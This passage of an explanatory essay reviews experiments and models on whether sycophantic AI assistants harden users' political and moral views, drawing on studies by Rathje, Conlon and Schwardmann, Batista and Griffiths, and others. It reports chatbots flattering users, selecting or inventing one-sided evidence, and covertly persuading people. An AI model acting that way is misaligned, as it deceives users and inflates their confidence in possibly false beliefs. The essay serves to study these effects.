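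A positive slope also doesn't prove that someone reasoned badly. An observer who knows that the juror is habitually too cautious can predict how her mind will change, even though she can't. If the claims she rates at 70% turn out to be true 85% of the time, good evidence will tend to move her beliefs further in the direction they already lean. Careless answers, by contrast, lower the slope. Someone who ticks 7 instead of their usual 6 will probably give a lower answer next time, whatever happens in between. This *regression to the mean* can make people look open-minded when they are only inconsistent, and it can hide real entrenchment. Researchers can deal with much of the problem by comparing the slope among people who used an assistant with that among similar people who did not.

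### What an experiment would need

That comparison requires a control group that has no chat. Without one, researchers may attribute to the assistant changes that come from answering the same question twice or from a few more minutes of thought. A comparison between two assistants cannot show by itself which of them changed people's views. If an agreeable assistant doesn't change people's opinions and a challenging one moderates them, the agreeable one will look polarizing by comparison. Ibrahim and colleagues note that affirming and challenging a user may each have effects, so they mainly compare the sycophantic assistant with a neutral one.

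The experiment should also include a default assistant, because most people use products without instructions to agree. An assistant with such instructions shows what sycophancy can do when a researcher increases it. A follow-up some weeks later would show whether the effects last. Researchers should also give participants a good counterargument, preferably at the follow-up, and ask for their opinions before and after it.

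Two experiments in *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) included something like this last step. In the first, 115 people researched a controversial topic, such as cancelling student debt, with either an ordinary search engine or a conversational one running on GPT-4. Both drew on the same balanced set of documents. Afterwards each person read two new articles, one from each side, and rated their agreement with each from 1 to 5. Opinions on the topic had hardly moved in any group, but people who had used conversational search rated the article from their own side about 1.8 points above the opposing one, compared with 0.8 points after ordinary search. In the second experiment, a conversational system biased towards the user's view widened the difference to 2.4 points.

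This looks like resistance that an opinion scale failed to detect. However, the difference could come partly from greater enthusiasm for the friendly article, and the researchers did not ask for opinions again after people read the two articles. Guess and Coppock's death penalty experiment showed that an argument can affect people who rate it poorly.

*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people agreed with a live opponent after talking to a chatbot. First, 83 people discussed whether economic growth helps the environment with a chatbot running on GPT-3.5, which agreed with them, disagreed with them or gave both sides. Each participant then discussed the question with a person who took the opposite view, and who was in fact a member of the research team following a script. Participants expressed agreement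 with this opponent in 49% of their exchanges if the chatbot had agreed with them, 39% if it had given both sides and 31% if it had disagreed. Only the difference between 49% and 31% was clearly more than chance.

So agreement from a chatbot, if anything, made people more accommodating towards a human opponent. But the script led towards a compromise, and the discussion ended only when both sides had reached one, so participants had little opportunity to be stubborn. They may also have picked up agreeable phrases from the chatbot without becoming easier to persuade. In both experiments, the challenge came immediately after the session with AI.

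### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Experiments like these guarantee that the topic comes up, but in everyday use it may not. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied 3,160 American voters who used a general-purpose chatbot built by the researchers. After four weeks of normal use, the researchers randomly divided them into three groups. For one group, the chatbot spent eight weeks covertly arguing against each person's position on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used the unmodified chatbot, and one of them finished with a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

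One open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times the 0.034 from eight weeks of covert persuasion, although the conversation's effect was measured immediately afterwards.

Many people in the covert persuasion group never received the arguments. The researchers had chosen basic income because it is relevant to everyday conversations about work and money, but after five weeks the subject had come up for only a third of the group. They then added an economics story to the daily news page and suggested economic topics on the home screen. Even so, basic income never came up for 40% of the group. Lack of exposure only partly explains the small effect, because the estimated effect on people who did receive the arguments was still only 0.068 SD. A passing remark in a conversation about something else is apparently much less persuasive than a discussion of the subject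 itself.

The experiment is relevant to exposure and duration, but it does not test sycophancy directly, because the chatbot argued against users' views. An assistant can flatter someone's political opinions only if politics comes up, and on this platform only 0.3% of conversations concerned immigration and 0.04% abortion. Velez and colleagues also cite an Anthropic analysis in which about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude during one week of September 2026 touched on politics, public policy or social issues. But a sycophantic assistant, unlike a covert persuader, does not have to steer the conversation, because the user raises the subject and states the opinion. For the minority who regularly do this, the low exposure that limited the covert chatbot would matter much less.

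Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the covert effect was building up over time. In a side experiment, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. This moved opinions by 0.168 SD, of which 0.101 SD (60%) remained three weeks later.

The results also give some reason to doubt that extreme views are the hardest to change. People whose views on basic income were further from the midpoint moved a little less in the open conversation, but this depended on how the researchers did the analysis. Covert persuasion affected them about as much as it affected everyone else.

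With one change, the same design could test resistance. Researchers could give one group a sycophantic assistant and another a neutral one for eight weeks, then have both groups go through the same openly persuasive conversation. With estimates as precise as those of Velez and colleagues, they could reliably detect whether the sycophantic assistant had weakened the conversation's effect by about a fifth.

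### Moral judgments after two weeks

A much smaller study reports more durable effects on moral judgments. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people in Hong Kong rate eight acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes a relative who performs badly. After four of the ratings, the participant spent five minutes discussing the act with a chatbot that covertly pushed against the rating, towards leniency if it was above 5 and towards strictness if it was below. After the other four, a chatbot discussed a harmless topic, such as cats and dogs.

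Two weeks later, 47 people rated the acts again. When the chatbot had argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 right after the conversation and was 6.8 at the follow-up. When it had argued for strictness, which happened with only 26 people, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7.

The immediate shift is fairly convincing, because ratings in the control condition stayed the same over those few minutes. The two-week result is less secure. The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, where regression to the mean also takes extreme answers, and high ratings in the control condition had fallen by the follow-up too. The study's main index counts any movement towards the middle as success for acts discussed with the persuasive chatbot, but for control acts it counts rises as positive and falls as negative, so drift from the two ends cancels out. Even with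 that advantage, the difference between the conditions after two weeks was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043). With 47 people, a few unusual participants could have produced or removed it.

The study does not contradict the field experiment, which had 60 times as many participants. Its conversations were each about the act being judged, so they resemble the single open conversation about basic income more than the passing remarks. The chatbot again argued against people's own judgments, so the study tests whether persuasion lasts, not whether agreement hardens a view. These judgments were also not firm convictions to begin with. Teng and colleagues chose acts that a separate group had found moderately wrong, and that group's average confidence in its verdicts was between 3.6 and 5.5 on a 9-point scale.

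## Experiments on whether agreement from AI hardens views

The persuasion studies do not settle the third premise, because their chatbots argued against people's opinions. Testing it requires an assistant that takes the user's side. Two groups of researchers have run large experiments of this kind. One found that agreeable chatbots made political attitudes more extreme. The other found that an ordinary assistant brought people with opposite inclinations closer together, even though it mostly gave each person arguments for what they already had in mind.

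### Chatbots with instructions to agree about politics

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments that the psychologist Steve Rathje and colleagues ran with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes their designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. The first experiment divided 1,083 Americans into four groups, three of which discussed gun control with GPT-4o. One group used the default assistant, one used a version instructed to affirm their perspective, and one used a version instructed to question their beliefs and open them to alternatives. The control group talked to a chatbot about owning dogs and cats. Everyone rated their support for gun control and their certainty before and after the chat. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, using GPT-5 and the topics of abortion,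 immigration and universal healthcare.

Iyer found that the sycophantic chatbot increased attitude extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04 points. The disagreeable chatbot reduced extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group, so it moderated people's views and didn't just seem moderating compared with the sycophantic one. These effects are small, roughly the difference between answering 80 and 83 on a 100-point scale, but they followed a single brief conversation on subjects that Americans have argued about for decades.

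The default assistant did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had predicted that it would. Conlon and Schwardmann, who ran the other large experiment, also read these results as showing that standard models have no effect. A small effect remains possible. With roughly 270 people in each group of the first experiment, the researchers could easily have missed an effect half as large as the sycophantic chatbot's.

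In the third experiment, Rathje and colleagues tested which part of sycophancy was responsible. They had 1,183 people talk to sycophantic or disagreeable versions of GPT-5, Claude or Gemini. Some versions gave facts about the issue, while others only validated the user or only disagreed. Among the chatbots that gave facts, the sycophantic ones left people with more extreme attitudes than the disagreeable ones did. When the chatbots gave no facts, taking the user's side made no difference to how extreme people's attitudes were. Validation made the conversations more enjoyable, but only the one-sided facts affected people's attitudes.

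That comparison is between two chatbots pushing in opposite directions, so part of the difference presumably comes from unwelcome facts moderating people's views. Judging by the figures of +2.68 and −2.28, each chatbot may account for about half of it. Even so, if the effect comes mostly from the selection of facts, training an assistant to stop flattering people would not be enough. It could be neutral in tone and still harden someone's view by giving only the evidence for it, which is also what a user gets by asking for the best case for his own side.

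A preregistered experiment on ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference, had similar results. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) varied whether an AI search tool returned information for or against the system, and whether its tone was neutral or highly sycophantic. The slant of the information strongly affected attitudes, and the sycophantic tone had a smaller effect. But most people know little about ranked-choice voting, so participants were probably forming an opinion rather than defending one they already held.

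Rathje and colleagues also found that people who had talked to sycophantic chatbots rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. The experiments show that a chatbot instructed to agree can harden political attitudes, but not that the change lasts or that these people would have been less responsive to a good counterargument the next day.

### Thirty decisions with an ordinary assistant

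Conlon and Schwardmann studied decisions instead of opinions. They took their 30 tasks from earlier research in behavioural economics, which kept them from choosing tasks likely to produce a particular result. Some tasks have a correct answer, such as working out a tax bill. Others depend on the person's values. In one, people decide how much of a contest winner's prize to give to the loser. In another, they say how much they support a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation.

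Before some of these decisions, people who had said which way they were leaning talked for up to four minutes with either the default assistant or one with an extra instruction to help them "feel confident in the way they're leaning". Half of the chats ran on GPT-4o and half on the newer GPT-5.2. The researchers supplied an editable opening message that described the problem and told the assistant which way the person was leaning.

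The default assistant was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it favoured the user's leaning, and it gave 63% more arguments for that leaning than against it. In all 30 tasks, it also agreed with people more than it disagreed and flattered them more than it criticised them. Yet the two camps' choices moved closer together. The table shows the effects compared with having no chat. A positive number means a move towards the higher choice, such as sending more money.

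| | Default assistant | More sycophantic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Share of its arguments that supported the user's leaning | 62% | 77% |
| Change among people leaning towards a higher choice | −0.11 SD | −0.01 SD |
| Change among people leaning towards a lower choice | +0.10 SD | +0.02 SD |
| Change in the gap between the two camps | −0.22 SD | −0.03 SD |

Without AI, the camps were 1.03 SD apart, so the default assistant closed about a fifth of the gap. The more sycophantic assistant had no detectable effect compared with no chat. The two assistants differed only in their instructions, so sycophancy evidently does push people apart, but in these tasks something else in the conversations brought them closer by at least as much.

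Conlon and Schwardmann think this other factor was information. More than a third of the default assistant's arguments still went against the user, and in tasks with a correct answer, people made more accurate choices after talking to it. The camps converged more when the assistant gave a larger share of opposing arguments or stated more facts. The length of the chat made no difference, and flattery did not seem to make criticism easier to accept. The balance of arguments predicted convergence better than how much the assistant agreed, and flattery predicted it least well, which fits Rathje and colleagues' finding about one-sided facts. These patterns within the conversations are only correlations. Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that people familiar with chatbots expect some flattery and discount it.

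The researchers described the experiment to 249 specialists in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields and asked what would happen if the assistant turned out to be sycophantic. Of these, 82.3% expected it to drive the camps apart. Only 2.4% correctly predicted both that the assistant would bring people together and that making it more sycophantic would weaken this effect. Most of the others who predicted convergence expected sycophancy to backfire, perhaps because they thought people would see through the flattery and reconsider. The question may have encouraged pessimistic answers because it drew attention to sycophancy before asking about its effects.

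#### Where the convergence might end

Comparing the two versions of the assistant gives a rough guess at how one-sided an assistant would have to be to drive people apart. Raising the share of supporting arguments from 62% to 77% reduced convergence by 0.18 SD, or about 0.012 SD per percentage point. If the relationship is linear, convergence would reach zero at a share of about 80%. An assistant that gave only supporting arguments would then widen the gap by about 0.24 SD, roughly as much as the default assistant narrowed it.

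This calculation goes beyond the data, and the relationship may not be linear. It matters because a rationalization on request consists almost entirely of supporting arguments. The man who asks for the best case for eating meat gets a much higher share of them than the average conversation in the experiment contained. He may discount the case because he knows he asked for a one-sided one, but the experiment did not test this, since no participant was assigned to request one.

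#### Reasons for caution about the headline figure

Three of the 30 tasks offered only two options, and these probably exaggerate the convergence. In one, people choose whether to cooperate with a stranger. Someone who leans towards cooperation and then cooperates has no more extreme option to choose. A conversation can therefore hardly make the camps' choices more extreme, while anything that changes a few minds brings them closer together. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced the choices in these three tasks with people's certainty that the option was right for them, the estimated convergence fell from 0.21 SD to 0.13 SD. The experts had to predict this second measure.

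Otherwise the result doesn't depend on a few unusual tasks. The estimate was toward convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks. Only one task, about how much people would pay for two bags of coffee, showed even weak statistical evidence of divergence. The eight tasks with a moral element showed no less convergence than the rest.

The increase in confidence is weaker evidence of hardening than it seems. People became more confident in their exact choices, but those choices had on average moved towards the other camp. On the separate question of which side the right choice lay on, such as above or below $1.50, the default assistant did not drive the camps apart, so there is no sign that people became surer of their initial leaning.

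The averages could still hide some people who became more committed to their view while others changed sides. Participants also decided minutes after first hearing about the problem, and there was no follow-up. The experiment shows that an ordinary assistant generally weakens a first inclination, but it does not show how one affects a conviction.

### A chatbot that belongs to a party

Those tasks left out party loyalty, among other things. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) asked 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans to choose a political issue that mattered to them and describe their position. A language model summarised each position, and participants could correct the summary before rating how strongly they agreed with it. They then talked briefly with a chatbot that presented itself as a member of their own party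 or the other one and either agreed or disagreed with them.

Participants' positions on the issue did not change detectably. Those who talked to a chatbot from their own party that agreed with them ended up no more extreme than those who talked to one from the opposing party that disagreed. Their feelings towards the parties did change. When a chatbot from the opposing party agreed with them, the gap in their warmth towards the two parties was 11% smaller than after talking to an agreeable chatbot from their own party. When a chatbot from their own party disagreed, the gap was about 7% smaller, mainly because they felt less warmly towards their own side. When 1,627 participants answered again at least four weeks later, nearly all of these effects had disappeared.

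This seems to conflict with Rathje and colleagues' finding that agreeing and disagreeing chatbots moved people about five points apart. One explanation is that people who have just approved a summary of their own opinion presumably agree with it strongly already, which leaves little room for agreement to rise. That can't explain why the disagreeing chatbots did not lower agreement. Perhaps people discounted arguments from a chatbot that openly took a party's side, or perhaps four exchanges were too few. The experiment also had no control group without a political chat, so it could not detect an effect that all four chatbots shared.

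Disagreement may also affect people with extreme views differently. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people talked to chatbots that argued from a political standpoint. The researchers' impression from the transcripts was that moderates seemed most open to persuasion, while people with more extreme views sometimes became entrenched in their reasoning when the chatbot disagreed. This differs from the average effect of Rathje and colleagues' disagreeable chatbots, which made attitudes less extreme. Both could be true if disagreement makes most people's views less extreme but entrenches a minority. In that case, developers could not prevent entrenchment simply by making assistants disagree with users.

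### Why the results differ

The results of the two large studies differ less than their titles suggest. In both, the default assistant did not harden people's views, and instructing it to be sycophantic moved the result toward hardening. Both studies used GPT-4o, so the underlying model does not explain the remaining difference. When instructed to agree, GPT-4o made attitudes to gun control more extreme, but with a similar instruction in the economic tasks, it still brought people's choices somewhat closer together, although GPT-5.2 did not.

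The subject matter probably explains more. Hardly anyone has a settled opinion about how to divide the winnings of a contest between strangers, so an assistant can easily mention something a person has not thought of. Someone who has opposed abortion for twenty years has heard the other side's arguments, and may belong to a church or party that expects its members to oppose it. Slanted but varied information might therefore change people's views a lot on dividing winnings but hardly at all on abortion, where it would then do less to offset the effect of one-sided encouragement. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may have stronger effects on subjects tied to people's identity. Their eight moral tasks do not test this, because none involves an issue that people vote or protest over.

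A third difference is that most of the economic decisions affected how much money people received, so a poor choice made to please oneself could reduce one's earnings. Ticking "strongly support" on a survey has no such effect, and people may do it to cheer for their side. This could account for some of the shift in answers in Rathje and colleagues' experiments. No study has yet separated the effect of the topic from the effect of the stakes. Researchers could do so by having people discuss gun control with a default or a sycophantic assistant and then divide real money between organisations that campaign for and against it.

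*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) comes closest to connecting these studies, though it is small. In it, 200 people discussed three policies, on social media moderation, a four-day working week and single-use plastics, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. These were the default, two versions that were sycophantic to different degrees, and an "objective" version instructed to judge claims on their merits and to disagree when appropriate. In a standard test, the default agreed with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the objective version and 89.5% for the most sycophantic.

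The four versions of the assistant did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions. But people who talked to the objective version were more likely to lose confidence in their opinions than people who talked to the default. With only about 50 people per version, and no group that skipped the chat, the experiment could have missed quite large effects on opinion. The result on confidence still suggests that an agreeable default may do harm even when it leaves people's views unchanged, by depriving them of doubts that a franker assistant would have raised.

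The strongest evidence against default assistants also concerns confidence. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) used a version of a classic psychological task in which people try to discover a hidden rule. They found that an unmodified model inflated confidence about as much as an explicitly sycophantic one. Because the task has a right answer, the extra confidence was clearly a mistake. In Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks with correct answers, by contrast, confidence and accuracy rose together. An ordinary assistant can apparently produce either result, depending on whether it provides information that tests the user's idea or only more of what the user was already looking at.

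The third premise therefore holds for assistants that are much more one-sided than usual, at least on political topics and while the conversation lasts. The best evidence suggests that default assistants leave people's positions unchanged or moderate them. It is still unclear whether default assistants make people too sure of their political and moral positions, because the clearest results on confidence come from puzzles and economic decisions.

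### Whether users want more agreement

If hardening requires an unusually sycophantic assistant, it matters whether companies have a reason to build one. Rathje and colleagues found that people consistently preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones and chose to talk to them when given the choice. People also considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, likewise found that people trusted and preferred sycophantic models when discussing personal conflicts. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with co-partisans and opponents, people were also less satisfied with conversations that defied their expectations.

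Those comparisons were mostly between an AI that agreed with people and one that challenged them. The results differ when a sycophantic assistant is compared with the default. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference between their default and either sycophantic version in how respectful, trustworthy or satisfying people found it. People rated the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, and less trustworthy than the default, even though it kept to correct answers far more often under pressure.

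Conlon and Schwardmann's participants slightly disliked the extra sycophancy. On five-point scales, they rated the more sycophantic assistant 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the default, and they were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. The model mattered more, as participants were about 5 percentage points more likely to want GPT-5.2 again than GPT-4o. These studies suggest that default assistants are already near the level of agreement people like best, so a company would gain little by increasing it and could lose users by removing it.

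To see what companies supply, the two economists sent their opening messages to 102 other models from 17 developers, including those behind the leading chat products as of September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About three-quarters were less sycophantic than the default assistant in the experiment, and all were less sycophantic than the version with the extra instruction. Sycophancy showed no upward trend after 2024. The chatbot in Rathje and colleagues' study, which was instructed to validate everything a user believed about gun control, was therefore probably more one-sided than anything the same user would meet in an ordinary product.

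Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that market forces are not making sycophancy worse, although OpenAI's flattering update of April 2025 did well with users in its trial. Their evidence on users comes from people who could earn money by deciding well, and who therefore had a reason to prefer useful advice to pleasant conversation that someone complaining to a chatbot about the government does not have. The participants were also less likely to want AI's help with moral decisions than with other kinds, so people who do take moral and political questions to an assistant may differ from them.

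The comparison of models is also limited because the models replied only to opening messages from a stranger, with no record of earlier conversations. Researchers at MIT found that assistants that remember their users tend to agree with them more, and a test without earlier conversations would miss this effect however many models it covered.

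## How selective agreement raises confidence even in a rational listener

An agreeable assistant could harden the views of someone with no wish to be proved right, so the effect does not require motivated reasoning, which is the usual explanation. A person who weighs evidence perfectly will still become too confident if she underestimates how readily the assistant agrees.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, shows how this happens. The rule is simplest with odds. Someone who is 70% sure of a claim gives it odds of 7 to 3, and after a reply from the assistant she should calculate

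new odds = old odds × (chance of this reply if the claim is true ÷ chance of it if the claim is false)

Agreement is therefore evidence only to the extent that true claims attract it more often than false ones.

### Three agreeing replies

Suppose she raises her claim in three separate conversations and the assistant agrees each time. She thinks it agrees with true claims 80% of the time and with false ones 30% of the time. Each agreement then multiplies her odds by 80 ÷ 30, or about 2.7. After three agreements, her odds are about 44 to 1, so she is 98% sure.

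But if the assistant really agrees with 95% of true claims and 85% of false ones, each agreement should multiply her odds by only 1.12, and all three together should raise her confidence from 70% to 77%. She thought the assistant would agree with a false claim three times in a row less than 3% of the time, but it would do so 61% of the time.

Her arithmetic is correct, and she is wrong only about the assistant. Someone who was 70% sure of the opposite could also have received three agreeing replies and reached 98%, and one of the two would then be almost certain of something false.

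The calculation also treats the replies as independent given the truth, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, one reply doesn't help predict the next. Three conversations with the same model may not meet this condition. If the second and third replies only repeat the first, she has in effect heard one agreement, and her confidence should rise no higher than 86%, even on her own optimistic assumptions.

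Disagreement from such an assistant is much stronger evidence than agreement. The assistant objects to 5% of true claims and 15% of false ones, so a single objection should lower her confidence from 70% to 44%.

### Examples that fit the user's idea

Assistants also supply evidence, and Batista and Griffiths analyse what happens when that evidence depends on the user's opinion. They imagine a rational user who tells a chatbot her hypothesis and receives an example in return. An unbiased chatbot draws its examples from the world, and with enough of them she will settle on the truth, provided it is among the hypotheses she is considering. A sycophantic chatbot draws its examples from what she would expect to see if her hypothesis were correct. If she mistakes these for a fair sample, she grows steadily more confident in her hypothesis, whether or not it is true.

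The argument assumes that people voice each hypothesis in proportion to their confidence in it. If 100 such people each gave a claim a 70% chance, about 70 would eventually become almost sure that it was true and about 30 almost sure that it was false, whether or not it was true. Everyone would become more certain without becoming better informed, but the martingale test of He et al. would not detect this because the average belief would stay at 70%.

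To test the idea on people, Batista and Griffiths adapted a task that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. The 557 participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to discover the rule behind them, which in this version was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, they stated a hypothesis and rated how likely it was to be correct, from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 gave them a new sequence. Someone who thinks the numbers must rise by 2 learns nothing from 8-10-12, which fits both his rule and the true one, but learns from 2-8-14 that his rule is too narrow.

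| Sequences from the chatbot | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Chosen to contradict the user's hypothesis | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Chosen to fit the user's hypothesis | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions on how to choose (default) | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People who saw random examples discovered the rule five times as often as people who used the default chatbot. The default chatbot raised confidence by only 5.4 points, so its main fault was failing to create the doubt that random examples did. That doubt was justified, since most people who saw random examples still hadn't found the rule.

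A fifth group talked to a chatbot that was told to praise their thinking but given no instructions about the sequences, and 11.8% of the group found the rule. Praise therefore did no visible harm beyond that of the default chatbot, which again suggests that the choice of evidence matters more than the warmth of the reply.

Uneven dropout weakens the comparison with random examples. In that group, 16.1% of participants left before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose examples fitted their hypothesis. If most of those who left were stuck, the 29.5% success rate is too high. But even counting all of them as failures would lower it to about 25%, still four times the default's. A more serious limit is that people are unlikely to have strong feelings about the number sequences used in the task. Batista and Griffiths say it remains open whether the same thing happens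 with deeply held political or social beliefs.

### Long conversations with an ideal reasoner

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated conversations of 100 rounds. They wanted to explain reports of people developing bizarre beliefs after long conversations with chatbots. Their simulated user begins undecided about a factual question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In each round she voices one of the two views, more often the one she finds more likely. The chatbot then looks at two new pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and reports one.

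An impartial chatbot picks evidence to report at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the view the user has just voiced, inventing evidence if necessary. If the user believes the chatbot is impartial, each report multiplies her odds by 1.5 in favour of the side it supports. She therefore becomes 99% sure of the false view once it has 12 more supporting reports than the true one.

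This happened in fewer than 1 in 100 conversations with an impartial chatbot, but in half of the conversations where every reply was sycophantic. The rate was significantly higher than the impartial chatbot's even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic.

Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced the problem but did not remove it. When the user voices the false view, at least one of the two pieces of evidence supports it 64% of the time, so a chatbot that always looks for support can honestly provide it that often. An impartial chatbot would provide it 40% of the time. Requiring true statements would not remove the problem for rationalizations written on request either, since every statement in an essay defending meat-eating could be true.

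Chandra and colleagues then simulated a user who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and estimated from its replies how often it was. False certainty became much rarer, but it was still more common than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, the user noticed the pattern and stopped trusting the replies. A chatbot that selected true facts misled this user more often than one that made facts up, probably because selection is harder to detect.

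Someone who knows the chatbot's strategy can still be misled. Chandra and colleagues compare her to the judge in a well-known economic model, in which a prosecutor decides what to investigate. Suppose that 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, and that the judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. The prosecutor chooses a test that flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 innocent ones. The judge knows how the test works, correctly concludes that a flagged defendant is 50% likely to be guilty, and convicts all 60. Her beliefs are accurate on average, but half of the people she convicts are innocent.

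In the simulation, the chatbot is the user's only source of evidence, whereas most people also have friends, newspapers and their own experience. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence from real conversations, using chat logs from people who showed delusional thinking. A statistical model in which person and chatbot influenced each other fitted the logs much better than one in which the person was the main driver. Over time, the strongest influence was from the chatbot's earlier messages to its later ones. All the logs came from people with delusions, so we can't tell from them how common such loops are.

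### Allowing for flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann offer a more reassuring model, which would explain why an ordinary assistant narrowed the gap between opposed people in their experiment and a more sycophantic one did not. In it, the assistant forms its own estimate of the best answer and then shifts it towards the user. A user who expects this subtracts the usual shift before taking the advice. For two users on opposite sides,

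change in gap = weight on advice × [2 × (actual shift − expected shift) − original gap]

Suppose two people hold positions of +2 and −2, and an assistant whose own estimate is 0 shifts its answer by 1 towards each of them, so they hear +1 and −1. Both give the assistant's advice a weight of a quarter. If they expect the shift, they work out that the assistant's estimate is 0 and end at +1.5 and −1.5. If they take the replies at face value, they end at +1.75 and −1.75, so they still converge, but by half as much. As in Burn-Murdoch's averaging formula, replies taken at face value would drive the two apart only if the replies were more extreme than the users' own positions.

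The two models differ partly because they describe different kinds of reply. Conlon and Schwardmann's assistant states a position, which can be more moderate than the user's. In the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, each reply counts for or against a claim, so every supportive reply raises the user's confidence. A real answer both states a position and counts for or against a claim, so which model fits better depends on which of these the user takes in.

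The reassuring result also depends on users knowing roughly how sycophantic their assistant is. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that people who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less often, which is what we would expect if experience had taught them to allow for flattery. But regular users also found the conversations 0.43 SD more useful, and the formula would also predict greater convergence if they simply gave the advice more weight.

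Other studies suggest that people know assistants flatter but misjudge how much. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 people worked on faulty machine-learning programs with two chatbots, one much more sycophantic than the other. Half of them described chatbots in everyday life as too agreeable, but only seven noticed that the two they had just used differed in agreeableness. Some blamed their own questions when the more sycophantic chatbot offered no alternatives. Sycophancy did less harm to the beliefs of frequent users, which gives some support to the idea that people learn from experience.

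Participants in *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) noticed that their opinions and the chatbot's had moved closer together, but by much less than the researchers measured. People trusted Naveed and Fain's default and most sycophantic assistants about equally, so they may also have missed a large difference. On a separate standard test, the default assistant answered correctly under pressure 59.6% of the time, and the most sycophantic one only 8.7%.

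The right allowance for sycophancy also varies between conversations. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that models became more sycophantic as users sounded more certain, most of all when a statement began with "I am convinced". The people with the firmest views therefore get the least informative agreement. In *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, Cheng and Reshidi (2026) also predict differences between topics. In their economic model, a company wants its assistant to look as reliable as advertised, and users check surprising answers more often than unsurprising ones. If this difference is large enough, the company does best by shifting some answers towards what users already believe, even though users do not reward agreement itself.

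Warning people about sycophancy does not seem to be enough to prevent its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people tell a chatbot about a real personal conflict and discuss it. The chatbot was instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. Some participants saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning made people trust the chatbot less and consider it less objective, by 0.1 to 0.2 SD, but did not reliably change how far they thought they had been in the right. The estimated reduction was 0.08 SD, and the data are compatible with anything from a reduction of 0.19 to an increase of 0.03, so the warning may have helped slightly. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a similar result for overconfidence in political discussions.

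The banner left out how often the chatbot would agree wrongly, which a user would need to know to correct for it. Even people who know a sender's incentives can trust biased messages too much, according to earlier experiments described in *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026). Chandra and colleagues describe an extreme case, an accountant called Eugene Torres who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. He eventually suspected the chatbot of flattering him, but his delusion kept deepening.

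### Whether this applies to moral claims

Bayes' rule deals with claims that are true or false, and philosophers disagree about whether moral claims are either. If they are, the calculation still applies, but nobody has a set of known answers to show how often an assistant agrees with the true ones. A user can learn from experience that an assistant flatters her about tax, because the tax office eventually corrects her, but she gets no such correction on moral questions. Researchers have the same problem, and Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2026) note in *BASIL* that tests of sycophancy based on known answers are of limited use for subjective questions. If there are no moral facts, a figure such as 98% cannot be accurate or inaccurate.

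Part of the account does not depend on this dispute. Suppose an assistant agrees with 90% of people who tell it that eating animals is acceptable, and with 90% of those who tell it that doing so is wrong. Whichever view is correct, the assistant is equally likely to agree with a correct view and an incorrect one. The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is then 1, so the assistant's agreement should leave both the meat-eater and the vegetarian exactly as sure as they were. The account also applies unchanged to the factual claims on which many moral opinions rest, such as whether fish feel pain or whether the death penalty deters murder.

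A moral principle can fail in the same way as the rule that numbers must rise by 2. Someone who believes that an act is wrong only if it harms somebody might ask an assistant for examples. Theft, assault and fraud all fit her principle, but they fit many broader principles too. A better test would be a promise to a dying friend that someone secretly breaks after the funeral. If she thinks breaking it is wrong even though it harms nobody, her principle is too narrow by her own standards. An assistant that lists only theft, assault and fraud will leave her more confident in a principle she would have revised after considering the broken promise.

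## Whether better arguments make partisans more partisan

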